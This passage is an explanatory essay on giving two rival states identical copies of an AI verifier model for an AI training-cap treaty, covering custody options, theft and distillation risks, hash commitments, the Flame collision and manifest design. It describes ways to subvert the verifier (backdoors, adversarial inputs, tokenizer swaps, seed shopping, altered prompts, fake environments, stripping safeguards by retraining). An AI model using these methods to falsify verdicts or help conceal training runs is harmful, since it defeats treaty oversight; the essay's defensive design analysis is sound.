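# Giving Each Rival State an Identical Copy of a Treaty-Verification AI

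## The proposal and the problem it answers

States that sign an arms-control agreement want to check that the other side is keeping it, but the other side often has good reason to hide the most useful evidence. An inspector who enters a weapons plant to count warheads may also learn how the plant builds them. Agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) have the same problem, since the records that show how much computing a laboratory has used also show what it is working on.

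One possible way around this is to use a verifier model, an AI model that reads evidence and judges whether a state is keeping an agreement. It could read records that no government would show a foreign official, and release only a verdict. The inspected state is the one whose compliance is in question, and the checking state is the one that relies on the verdict. In a treaty between two rivals, each would have both roles.

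Neither rival state will want the other to hold the only copy of the verifier model. The proposal is to give each state a complete, identical copy and have each check that the other has not altered its own. The main alternative is joint custody, in which a single copy works only if both states take part.

### An example: a cap on training runs

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to cap the size of AI training runs. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a common measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second complete about 10²⁵ operations in thirty days. If each chip draws a kilowatt, the site uses ten megawatts throughout the run, not counting cooling. A large run therefore leaves traces in several places.

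A and B adopt a verifier model with 400 billion weights to look for such traces. It reads data-centre logs, power records and satellite images, and answers "consistent", "inconsistent" or "more evidence needed". If the logs show idle chips in a month when the site drew its full ten megawatts, the model should answer "inconsistent", or at least "more evidence needed".

The short list of answers protects A's secrets. Each verdict is one of three possibilities, so it carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. A hundred verdicts on one data centre can therefore disclose fewer than 160 bits, the space taken up by twenty characters of plain text. This bound fails if anything besides the verdict leaks, such as the time the model took to reach it. The bound also grows with the number of questions B may ask, so the treaty would have to limit that number too.

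The states are imaginary, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed a similar cap. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of it because the parties do not trust one another.

### Where US-China talks stand

No government appears to have adopted a verifier model for any agreement, and the talks where one might come up began only recently. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which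 differ mainly in vocabulary, with the American one using "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the talks might produce an incident notification mechanism but did not expect them to take up comprehensive AI governance.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That falls well short of checking each other's compliance with an agreement. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. Bessent said afterwards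 that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it. Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was confirmed for the 27th. It is unclear whether that round took place or what resulted from it.

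Researchers have gone further than the diplomats, though so far only with recommendations. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which asks how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods, and says that these vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing. The think tank IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on a Tsinghua University site, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

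### The closest published designs

A small literature discusses AIs that two parties trust with data they will not show each other. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research group Forethought, presents the idea as an audit. In this scenario, one organisation wants to convince another of something about its work without opening its files. The two jointly contract an AI auditor and specify the questions. The auditor goes through all of the first organisation's data, asks for items that seem important and missing, and writes a report. The report gives the auditor's conclusions, describes how good its access was, and states whether it encountered attempts to distort its findings. Both organisations receive the report, and the data is then deleted from the auditor's servers.

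Forethought orders its six sketches roughly by how achievable they are, and this one comes last. The group calls it technologically difficult because the really useful versions may need very high reliability. Part of the difficulty is that the organisation under audit may doctor the data it hands over, perhaps with the help of its own AI. A data centre with something to hide would also have a strong motive to place the auditing AI in a fake environment, and one of the starter projects Forethought suggests is a system that tries to detect whether its environment is real.

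Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, state the idea more formally. In their setting, n parties each hold private data xᵢ and want to compute an agreed function, y = F(x₁, …, xₙ). Cryptographic protocols can compute such a function without any party revealing its data. They work well when F is small and precise, but a question such as "Are these logs consistent with the treaty?" is neither. Shumailov and colleagues propose that a capable AI model compute F instead, inside what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, and limits on what may go in and come out. The environment must keep the model from retaining anything between uses and must control every path by which information could leave. The parties also need a way to verify that the agreed model and prompt are the ones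 in use.

The simplest example is a pair of people who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. Each enters a 32-bit integer, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second". The three permitted answers in the treaty between A and B limit disclosure in the same way. In a more physical example, the model is built directly into hardware. The parties radiograph the hardware and compare the images with blueprints, enclose the hardware in a Faraday cage to block radio signals, and switch the power off and on to clear its memory.

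In a model environment, the parties give up cryptographic proof, which rests on mathematical assumptions, and rely instead on heuristic assumptions about the model and its surroundings. Shumailov and colleagues also assume that somebody has already vetted the model for known vulnerabilities and backdoors. A backdoor is a fault planted in a model to make it misjudge inputs that carry a secret trigger.

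Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, object that this earlier work gave no concrete details, and they built a prototype. It runs a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip designed to keep the computer's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. They trained the model to resist repeating its private inputs word for word, and added a monitor that rewrites any output that still reveals sensitive information. In one test task, which resembles the treaty case, one party submits a private document and the others ask free-text questions about it. The others should learn the answers without learning the sensitive passages. Duddu and He report that the added protections lowered the model's performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. They also report that running a language model using cryptography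 alone takes hundreds of seconds for each token, which is a word or a piece of one.

The prototype requires every party to trust the chip's manufacturer, which rivals may not be willing to do. With a chip from Intel or Nvidia, for example, a Chinese government would be relying on an American company to vouch for the verdicts. Attacks that infer secrets from side effects of the computation are also outside the design's scope.

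### Who holds the model

These designs leave custody largely unsettled. Shumailov and colleagues say that no standard exists for who should run the environment, and suggest a neutral host that all participants trust. Two companies in a commercial dispute can probably find such a host, but two great powers may not. A host with the only copy of the verifier model would have power over both states, and each would worry about what the other had offered the host.

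If A keeps the only copy, A can alter it. A could retrain the model until it always classified A's logs as "consistent", add a line to the prompt, or run a different model. B would see only one-word verdicts and couldn't tell from them which model or prompt had produced them.

Joint custody prevents this. The states might encrypt the weights under a key split between them, or put the computer in a room with two locks. But each state can then prevent the model from running at all, and the state that expects an unwelcome verdict has the strongest reason to do so. If A withheld its half of the key in the same week that satellites detected new cooling equipment at a data centre, B would suspect a violation. But A could still blame a technical fault or an unrelated dispute, and B would have only its suspicion instead of the verdict the treaty promised.

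If each state has its own identical copy, A cannot switch off B's copy, and nothing A does to its own copy changes B's. The arrangement would work in four steps.

1. A and B agree on a model. They settle the weights, the prompt, the permitted inputs and answers, and the software that runs the model. They record all this in a manifest, the signed list of every file and setting that determines the verifier model's answers, with a hash for each. A hash is a short string, computed from a file, that changes if any part of the file changes.
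2. They commit to it. Both states publish the hashes before the first case arises. A hash published in advance like this is a commitment: it binds a party to a file or value before anyone uses or reveals it.
3. Each state takes the files. At two bytes per weight, 400 billion weights come to 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive. Both states now have white-box access, meaning that they possess the weights and can examine every internal calculation. Joint custody could instead limit them to query-only access, the ability to submit inputs and see answers.
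4. They check each use. The chip that runs A's copy can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software and files it has loaded, and B compares this with the manifest. Where B has the same evidence, it can also rely on recomputation, which means running the same input through its own copy and comparing the answers.

No published paper appears to set out these steps as one scheme, but there is work on each step. Combining them is an inference from that work.

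### Shared and secret evidence

The second copy's value to B depends on whether B can see the evidence. Both copies can run on shared evidence, which both states are allowed to see. In the example, this would cover satellite images and perhaps the total power that each data centre draws from the grid. B can run its own copy on this evidence, on its own computers, and get a verdict without A's help.

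Secret evidence is evidence that only the inspected state may see. It includes A's detailed logs, because B could learn from them which models A is training and how. Only A's copy can run on these logs, so B receives a verdict and an attestation but cannot repeat the calculation. Even a perfect attestation covers only the software and files on the chip, so B cannot determine from it whether A fed in the real logs.

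Checking is easiest when the states share the evidence, but that is also when they need a verifier model least, since B could give the same images to its own analysts or to any other model. The agreed model still adds a common standard, because A cannot dismiss a verdict of "inconsistent" as the work of a biased analyst when its own copy gives the same answer. When the evidence is secret, the model does something that none of B's analysts could do, but B also has to take the most on trust.

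### Secrecy, integrity and soundness

It is easy to call a model "secure" and mean any of several things. Secrecy concerns who can read the weights. Integrity concerns whether anyone has changed them. Soundness concerns whether the verdicts are right. (Secrecy in this sense is separate from the privacy of the evidence. A's logs can stay private even if the whole world has the weights.)

A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. If A locks the only copy in a vault, the weights may be secret, but A can still change them. If the model already had a backdoor when A and B adopted it, both copies will match the agreed hash and give the same wrong answer.

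The two states deliberately give up secrecy between them by holding identical copies of the model. Neither then has any reason to steal it from the other, although outsiders still might. In return, both states can check the model's integrity much better. The trade may weaken soundness, however, because a state that holds the weights can search for adversarial inputs in private, for as long as it likes. An adversarial input is one constructed to make a model give a wrong answer.

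Shumailov and colleagues faced the same conflict in their design. They note that a model environment built on trusted execution environments is in practice restricted to open models, whose weights are known, because full attestation is otherwise impractical or even impossible. They also warn that open models may not be the preferred choice because they allow adversarial examples to be constructed efficiently offline. A and B would not publish their verifier, which would keep most attackers away from it, but the two parties that have it would be the ones whose conduct it checks.

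## What identical copies do to the risk of theft

If A and B have identical copies of the verifier, neither has a motive to steal the other's. It is less clear how many of the usual worries about stolen models this removes.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) make the closest published version of the argument in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, though they are writing about the race to build the most powerful AI. They point out that a model is non-rivalrous, meaning one country can use it without interfering with another's use, and that copying it is effectively free. A country that gave its rival every new model would still have those models and would lose only its lead. If both countries did this, neither could win a decisive military advantage from having the better AI.

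Goldstein and Salib call the simplest version of this idea naive, because a country could secretly develop a better model and share a worse one. They propose a joint laboratory instead. The two countries would split the computing power for running its models about equally, since the same model is worth much less to a country with 10,000 times less computing power. Each country would also tune its version to its own values.

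A treaty verifier avoids some of these difficulties. B needs only the model that A agreed to run, even if A has a better one, and the manifest records which model that is. Unequal computing power matters little if the treaty calls for only a few verdicts a month. But separately tuned versions would ruin the scheme, because they could disagree about the same satellite image.

The case for identical copies looks strongest when compared with a theft under joint custody. If state A secretly copies a model that it is supposed to control jointly with state B, A can use the model without B's consent and look for inputs that fool it, while B goes on trusting its verdicts. With identical copies, each state knows from the start that the other has the weights, so each can plan for it.

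### Comparison with joint custody

Joint custody of a model is harder to build than a door with two locks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes several methods, which it calls shared model governance. One is to give each party a different part of the weights. Another is to split every weight w into two shares, s_A and s_B, so that s_A + s_B = w. If s_A is a random number and the addition wraps round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, neither state can learn anything about w from its own share. The states run the model by exchanging messages based on their shares, and the whole model never exists in one place.

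A thief would need both halves, but the method is very slow. Duddu and He's figure for cryptography alone was hundreds of seconds per token. Even at one hundred seconds per token, a thousand tokens of reasoning before a verdict would take more than a day.

A more practical version keeps the weights encrypted and decrypts them inside a guarded machine when both states agree to run the AI. Whoever controls the building that houses the machine has the best chance of extracting the weights. Attestation already protects customers who share a commercial cloud, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial, though narrowing, gap between that protection and a system that could resist a state with physical access.

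When enough parties share control of a model, requiring only some of them to agree to unlock it can weaken each party's veto. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that nine founding countries each hold part of an encrypted model and that two-thirds of them must agree to decrypt it, to stop the United States from seizing the project. Six countries can unlock the model, so it takes four to block it. With only two states, both have to agree, so either can block it.

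*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares shared control of AI with permissive action links, locks that require several authorised people to release a nuclear weapon, and warns that a veto could give each holder enormous power. The comparison fits a verifier poorly, because a nuclear lock that stays shut is usually safe, while a verifier that stays switched off benefits the state that is cheating. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, multiparty cryptographic control has no prototype even for training runs, and the problem of what to do when a signatory does not respond remains unsolved.

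*Alteration.* With identical copies, A can alter its own copy at any time, and B relies on hashes and attestation to find out. Joint custody can prevent some of these changes. In the simple scheme above, though, A can add a number d to its share, which changes the weight to w + d without B noticing. Cryptographers fix this by attaching to each share a tag that exposes any change.

Joint custody is clearly better at preventing A from using the model for work the treaty does not cover, because B can refuse to take part. Once A has its own copy, it can do that work without B.

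### Theft by outsiders

A third state or a criminal group still has as much reason to steal the verifier, and now has two places to steal it from. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 2% chance of success against A in a given year and a 20% chance against B. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.98 × 0.80, or about 22%, so A gets little benefit from its careful security.

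The states could agree on a minimum security standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, designed to be introduced within six to twelve months. Foreign intelligence services are harder to defend against. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) lists securing weights against theft among the projects that must start early to be ready for a treaty.

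Identical copies also make a leak hard to trace. Someone who shares a confidential file can hide a different mark in each copy and later see whose copy leaked. A and B can't do this with the weights, because two differently marked files would have different hashes. If the verifier appeared on a criminal forum, each state could blame the other's security. Either could also hand its copy to an ally and claim it was stolen.

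### Retraining a copy for other purposes

A state with the weights can use the model for other purposes. With some retraining, the verifier might look for military sites in satellite images or sort through logs stolen from foreign companies. It could also give good advice on how to hide a training run, because it has learned what a hidden one looks like.

Safeguards trained into the model would not prevent this. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that organisations with the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that further training can weaken its protections without reducing its performance. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University,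 calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". Both warnings are about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but A and B would have the same access to their verifier's weights.

The treaty's own checks would not catch the retraining either. A can retrain a duplicate on another machine and leave its official copy, which produces the verdicts, untouched. The official copy would then pass every inspection, and B can't inspect a duplicate it doesn't know about.

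One partial remedy is model locking, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. Chips encrypt the weights, and the model cannot run outside an approved environment unless an oversight body releases a key. Locking each state's copy would make it harder to duplicate. But this would bring back part of the blocking problem, because somebody would control the key. Locking also would not stop a state from misusing its copy inside the approved environment.

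### What the less advanced state gains

If state A is ahead of state B in AI and A's laboratories built the verifier, giving each state a copy gives B the whole model. Under joint custody, B might have received only the verifier's verdicts.

B could easily learn some of A's methods from its copy. The shapes of the weight files, together with the software that runs them, reveal the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and connections. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists the architecture among the things a developer should in principle protect, along with every stage from data to final training. B couldn't read the training data or procedure directly from the weights, so it would have the finished model but only part of the method for making it.

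B could also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which doesn't require the weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and says the practice makes development faster and cheaper. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

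A company that sells access to its model can limit or ban suspicious customers, but A can do neither once B has the weights. B can then train its own models on the exact probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, as well as on the text it produces. Just Security points out that it is difficult to measure from outside how much capability a distillation campaign adds. A would have the same difficulty working out how much it had given away.

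### Building the verifier from public models

These risks shrink if the verifier is no more capable than the models both states already have. The easiest way to arrange this is to start from an open-weight model. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* recounts that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, are now public too, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. If the verifier were a version of such a model, only the extra training for treaty work would be worth stealing. B could retrain the public model for other purposes with or without a treaty.

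The price is a weaker verifier, and estimates of how much weaker vary:

- In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of three months behind the best closed ones on its general index of capability. Its estimate in May 2026 was four months, a gap about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it. On 3 December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.
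- Tom's Hardware thought in November that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months, because of tighter export controls and better defences against distillation.

The true gap may be larger than the public scores suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The same correction would turn Epoch AI's figure of four months into nearly eight months.

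A verifier a few months behind the frontier could probably still compare a power bill with a log, but it might fail against a state that uses its best models to doctor the evidence. It would also need some skills in which open models lag further. Spotting tampered logs is partly a cybersecurity task, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap there at six to seven months. Open models also trailed by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A verifier that reads satellite images needs some of the same ability.

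The risk extends beyond the verifier's general capability. To recognise a disguised training run, the verifier may need information about how leading laboratories train their models and how they could divide a large run into smaller ones. Both states would be reluctant to give each other a file containing that information.

State A could instead offer one of its own closed models once it was nine months old and public models had roughly caught up. That would limit how much capability State B gained, but B might still learn methods from the weights that it had not worked out itself, since two models can reach the same score in different ways.

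Governments may not allow even this. Three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government issued an export-control directive, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats as a sign that access to leading models is becoming a national security question. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes the American controls as a de facto licensing system and says that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. If China does close them, public models could fall further behind, along with any verifier built on them.

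### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare areas of safety research by the risk that joint work would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help one rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm. They judge verification mechanisms and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure or methods for evaluating models.

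Verification carries relatively little risk because it usually confirms a claim someone has already made. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used does little to improve the next model. Evaluation is riskier because it can involve techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model, which a rival could use to improve its own.

Bucknall and colleagues also give a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. Both countries benefited from preventing an unauthorised detonation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

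A verifier model is a verification mechanism, but unlike a lock such as a permissive action link, it could be retrained for other work, like studying satellite photographs. The Open Skies Treaty, another of Bucknall and colleagues' examples, may be a better guide. Its members let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution the treaty fixes in advance. A and B could similarly agree on how capable their verifier should be before they choose one, and accept that it will miss some things.

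Even a modestly capable verifier could be dangerous if one state sabotaged it during development. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival might insert a "verification backdoor" to fake compliance. They suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. A and B could do this for the software around the verifier and, if they started from public weights, for much of the model too.

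## How a hash fixes which model was agreed

Once A and B have settled on a verifier, each must be able to show at any later date that a given copy is the one they agreed on. Comparing two hashes is much easier than bringing two 800-gigabyte files together and comparing them.

Programmers usually write a 256-bit hash as 64 characters, however large the file. If A alters a single weight, about half of the hash's bits change. There are far more possible 800-gigabyte files than possible hashes, so many files must share each hash. The treaty depends on nobody being able to find two files with the same hash.

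### Swapping the file before or after agreement

Suppose A and B have published the hash, and A now wants a doctored model with the same hash. Cryptographers call such a file a second preimage. If the hash function has no flaws, A can only keep making small changes to the doctored file and hashing it again until the hash matches. Each attempt has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, so A would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts on average.

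Real hash functions can fall a little short of this. *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, gives the strength of SHA-256, a common choice, as 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. The verifier has 12.5 billion such blocks, so L is about 33.5 and A would need roughly 2²²² steps, which is still infeasible.

A has an easier task if it built the verifier, because it can prepare two files before B has seen either. It needs only a collision, meaning any two files with the same hash. This is easier for the same reason that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday, while you would have to ask about 253 people for an even chance of finding one who shares yours. A could make many harmless variants of an honest model and many of a doctored one, and search for a matching hash between the two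 sets. It would then give B the honest file, agree on its hash, and run the doctored one. The search takes about 2¹²⁸ steps with a 256-bit hash.

Even 2¹²⁸ steps are too many for brute force. If each of A's ten thousand chips could try ten billion files a second, the search would take about 10¹⁷ years. B can also protect itself against collisions that A prepared in advance. After A has handed over its file, B picks a random number, and both states put that number in front of the file before hashing it. Any prepared collision is then very unlikely to work, so A would have to find a second preimage.

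Publishing a hash should not reveal the model either. A good hash function has preimage resistance, meaning nobody can work back from the hash to a file that produces it. This protects the weights, but a short item is easy to guess. If the manifest contains the hash of a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, an outsider can hash all 101 two-decimal values and see which one matches. The states can prevent this by adding a long random number to each short item before hashing it.

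### The forged certificate in Flame

A flaw in the hash function is a greater danger than brute force. In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers mainly in Iran. Malware experts were nearly certain that a state had built it. Flame spread disguised as a Windows security update, with a signature that every version of Windows accepted.

The forgery relied on MD5, a 128-bit hash function from 1991. A digital signature covers a document's hash, so it is also valid for any other document with the same hash. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. The first looked innocuous, and they got a Microsoft licensing service to sign it. They then copied the signature to the second certificate, which let them sign software as if they were Microsoft.

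Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* (2015), reconstructed much of the method from the one certificate that survived. It was a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker starts with two different texts, P and P′, and computes short random-looking strings, C and C′, so that P followed by C has the same hash as P′ followed by C′. Their closest reconstruction needed about 2⁴⁹·³ basic MD5 operations, or some 40,000 hours on one processor core. An attacker with 560 cores could make an attempt every three days. Brute force would have taken nearly 50,000 times as much computation.

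A state could use the same trick to cheat on the verifier. P would be the honest weights and P′ the doctored ones, and a few hundred unusual bytes would be almost impossible to notice in an 800-gigabyte file.

Stevens said in 2012 that the attack had required "world-class cryptanalysis", according to CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked. He and Fillinger later found that several parts of the attack were less efficient than published methods. Researchers had shown in 2004 that MD5 was broken, so Flame's makers didn't need a secret breakthrough. Microsoft knew about the weakness and had been moving to better hash functions since at least 2008, but it overlooked the licensing service, and its software still accepted old MD5 signatures.

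A treaty could easily last longer than the 13 years between MD5's introduction and its first practical break. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests hashing the same data with several functions in parallel and checking each result separately. A flaw in one function would then not be enough for a forger, who would need two files that match under all of them. The paper does not work out how much strength this adds, and two 256-bit hashes may be much weaker against brute force than one ideal 512-bit hash. The main benefit is that the states would have time to replace a function after somebody breaks it.

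Including both a SHA-256 hash and an SM3 hash in the manifest could also help politically. The US National Security Agency designed SHA-256, and SM3 is a Chinese national standard, so neither government would have to rely entirely on the other's algorithm.

### Hashing 800 gigabytes

SHA-256 works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed up a single long hash. A hash tree solves this. In the example, A and B cut the file into blocks of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes), which gives 11,921 blocks, the last one slightly short. They hash each block separately, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. The pairing takes 14 rounds, because 11,921 is between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴.

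The tree also lets someone check one block without the rest of the file. The checker needs the block, the root, and the neighbouring hash at each of the 14 levels. The checker then recomputes the path up the tree and compares the result with the root. The 14 neighbouring hashes take up 448 bytes, at 32 bytes each.

A simpler design, used in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) to record the stages of a training run, hashes all the blocks in parallel and then hashes the list of results. Checking one block against that final hash requires the other 11,920 block hashes, or about 381 kilobytes. This would make little difference to B, which has its own copy of the file, but it could be a problem for a small tamper-resistant device next to A's machine if the device has room for little more than the root.

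*Sentry* (2025) describes ways to hash a model on the graphics chips that run it. Its baseline method first copies the weights into one continuous stretch of memory, which doubles the memory required. Another method hashes each layer separately, then combines the layer hashes into one for the whole model. If A's copy failed a check, the layer hashes would show which layers differed between the two copies.

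The hash must also depend on the order of the blocks, or an attacker could rearrange the weights without changing the result. One of *Sentry*'s methods uses a type of hash that gives the same total in any order, so it adds each block's position to the block before hashing it. A and B would have to write down details like this, along with the block size, because 32 MiB blocks and 64 MiB blocks would give different roots for identical files.

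For a treaty that calls for a few verdicts a month, B may as well insist on checking the whole file. At 2 gigabytes a second this takes 400 seconds, which is under seven minutes, and a second hash function would at most double that. Checking a random sample of blocks would be faster but could easily miss a small change. If A has altered a fraction f of the blocks, k random checks miss every altered one with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. With 300 checks, the chance of a miss is about 5% if A has changed 1% of the blocks, but more than 97% if A has changed only one block, which contains 33.5 million weights. To have a 95% chance of finding that one block, B would have to read 95% of the file.

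### What the manifest has to cover

A model's verdict depends on much more than its weights. If the manifest omits something, A can change it freely.

| Item | What A could do if the manifest omitted it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Retrain the model until it favours A |
| Number format | Round every weight from 16 bits to 4 while loading it, so that the model misses subtle discrepancies |
| Tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbers) | Make the model read one word as another |
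| Instructions | Add a line that tells the model to excuse gaps in the logs |
| Inference code (the software that runs the model) | Drop some of the evidence before the model reads it |
| Random seeds | Run the model repeatedly and report the best answer |
| Decision thresholds | Raise the score needed for "inconsistent" from 0.5 to 0.9 |

In every row but the first, the hash of the weights file would still match.

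The tokenizer is easy to overlook. A language model receives text as a series of numbers, and the tokenizer determines which number stands for each word or piece of a word. Suppose "idle" is number 48,112 and "active" is number 5,107. A swaps the two entries, then submits logs from the month when its chips were supposedly idle but the site drew its full ten megawatts. The model now receives a log of active chips and a matching power record, so it outputs "consistent". A has changed only two lines in a file of a few megabytes, and all 400 billion weights are still exactly as agreed.

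Language models often choose each word partly at random, and a number called the seed determines those choices. If the model answers "consistent" only 10% of the time on some damning evidence, A can run it with 22 different seeds and have a 90% chance of getting that answer at least once. The manifest should either specify that randomness is turned off or include a rule for setting the seed. For example, A could publish a hash that commits it to its evidence before B supplies the seed.

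The manifest needs two entries for the inference code, a hash of the source code and a hash of the compiled program. B can read the source code, but A's machine runs the compiled version, and a compiler can insert almost anything. If both states compile the same source with the same tools, and the build process is exactly repeatable, they should get the same program and can add its hash to the manifest.

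The states also have to guard against extra files. Some software loads any extra settings file it finds in the model's folder, so the machine should not start if the folder contains anything that is not in the manifest. The states should probably also ban file formats that can run commands as they load, such as Python's "pickle" format.

Treaty researchers have reached similar conclusions. Scher and Thiergart want to establish that a state uses the same code and weights that it evaluated. Harack and colleagues suggest a single commitment to all the code and settings needed to run a model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns against signing each file separately, because the files can stop matching. A could then combine the current weights with last year's tokenizer, and both would have valid signatures.

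A and B might add a record of how they made the model. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a hash tree that covers the starting weights, the hashes of the training data and the details of the procedure. Someone with the data can later repeat all or part of the training and check whether the result is the same. A full repeat would be extremely expensive for a model with 400 billion weights. The model's hash cannot reveal a fault that A planted before the two states hashed the model, so the record would still help B if it later suspected one.

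### Signing and distribution

Both states sign the manifest, because a hash identifies a set of files but does not show who agreed to them. Each state signs with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with that state's public key. Before signing, they put the manifest into a standard form, since a stray space would change its hash. Anyone who checks a copy later confirms the signatures, recomputes the hash of every file on the disk, and fails the copy if any hash differs from the one in the manifest.

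Software companies have started to do much of this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signing models of any size. An OMS signature is a separate file, so adding it doesn't alter the model, and it covers a list of files with a hash for each. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its main catalogue this way since March 2025. The OMS project also provides free software for signing and checking models, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of it.

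Related standards cover other parts of the package. SLSA, a set of industry guidelines for securing software, now has a source-code track that would suit the inference code. ModelPack, a project at the cloud software foundation CNCF (2025), defines a vendor-neutral way to package a model's files.

A and B could use OMS with few changes. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, its section for custom fields was not yet supported, but the states could put the seeds and thresholds in an ordinary settings file and hash it. The signature would serve a different purpose, though. A company signs a model to show where it came from, and customers decide whether they trust the company. B does not trust A, and wants A's signature so that A cannot later claim to have agreed to different instructions.

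Thieves can steal signing keys. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds breach as an example of the consequences and suggests Sigstore's short-lived certificates as one remedy. Two rival governments may not want to depend on an outside service for certificates, but OMS also accepts plain keys that each state makes for itself, and the *model-signing* software can use keys kept in dedicated hardware. Requiring two signatures also gives some protection, because a thief with A's key could not produce a valid manifest without B's key.

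Both states should sign soon after training ends, because any delay gives an insider time to alter the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing when training ends and again at publication.

Even an untrusted courier can then carry the drives, because any change to the file on the way will change its hash. If one block arrives damaged, the two states can follow the mismatch down the tree and replace only that 64 MiB block instead of all 800 gigabytes. But each state should write its own hashing program, because one supplied by A could print the expected 64 characters whatever the file contained.

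A would then check its copy again just before loading it. This check doesn't establish that the chips are running the file A hashed, so attestation is needed for that.

### Replacing and withdrawing a version

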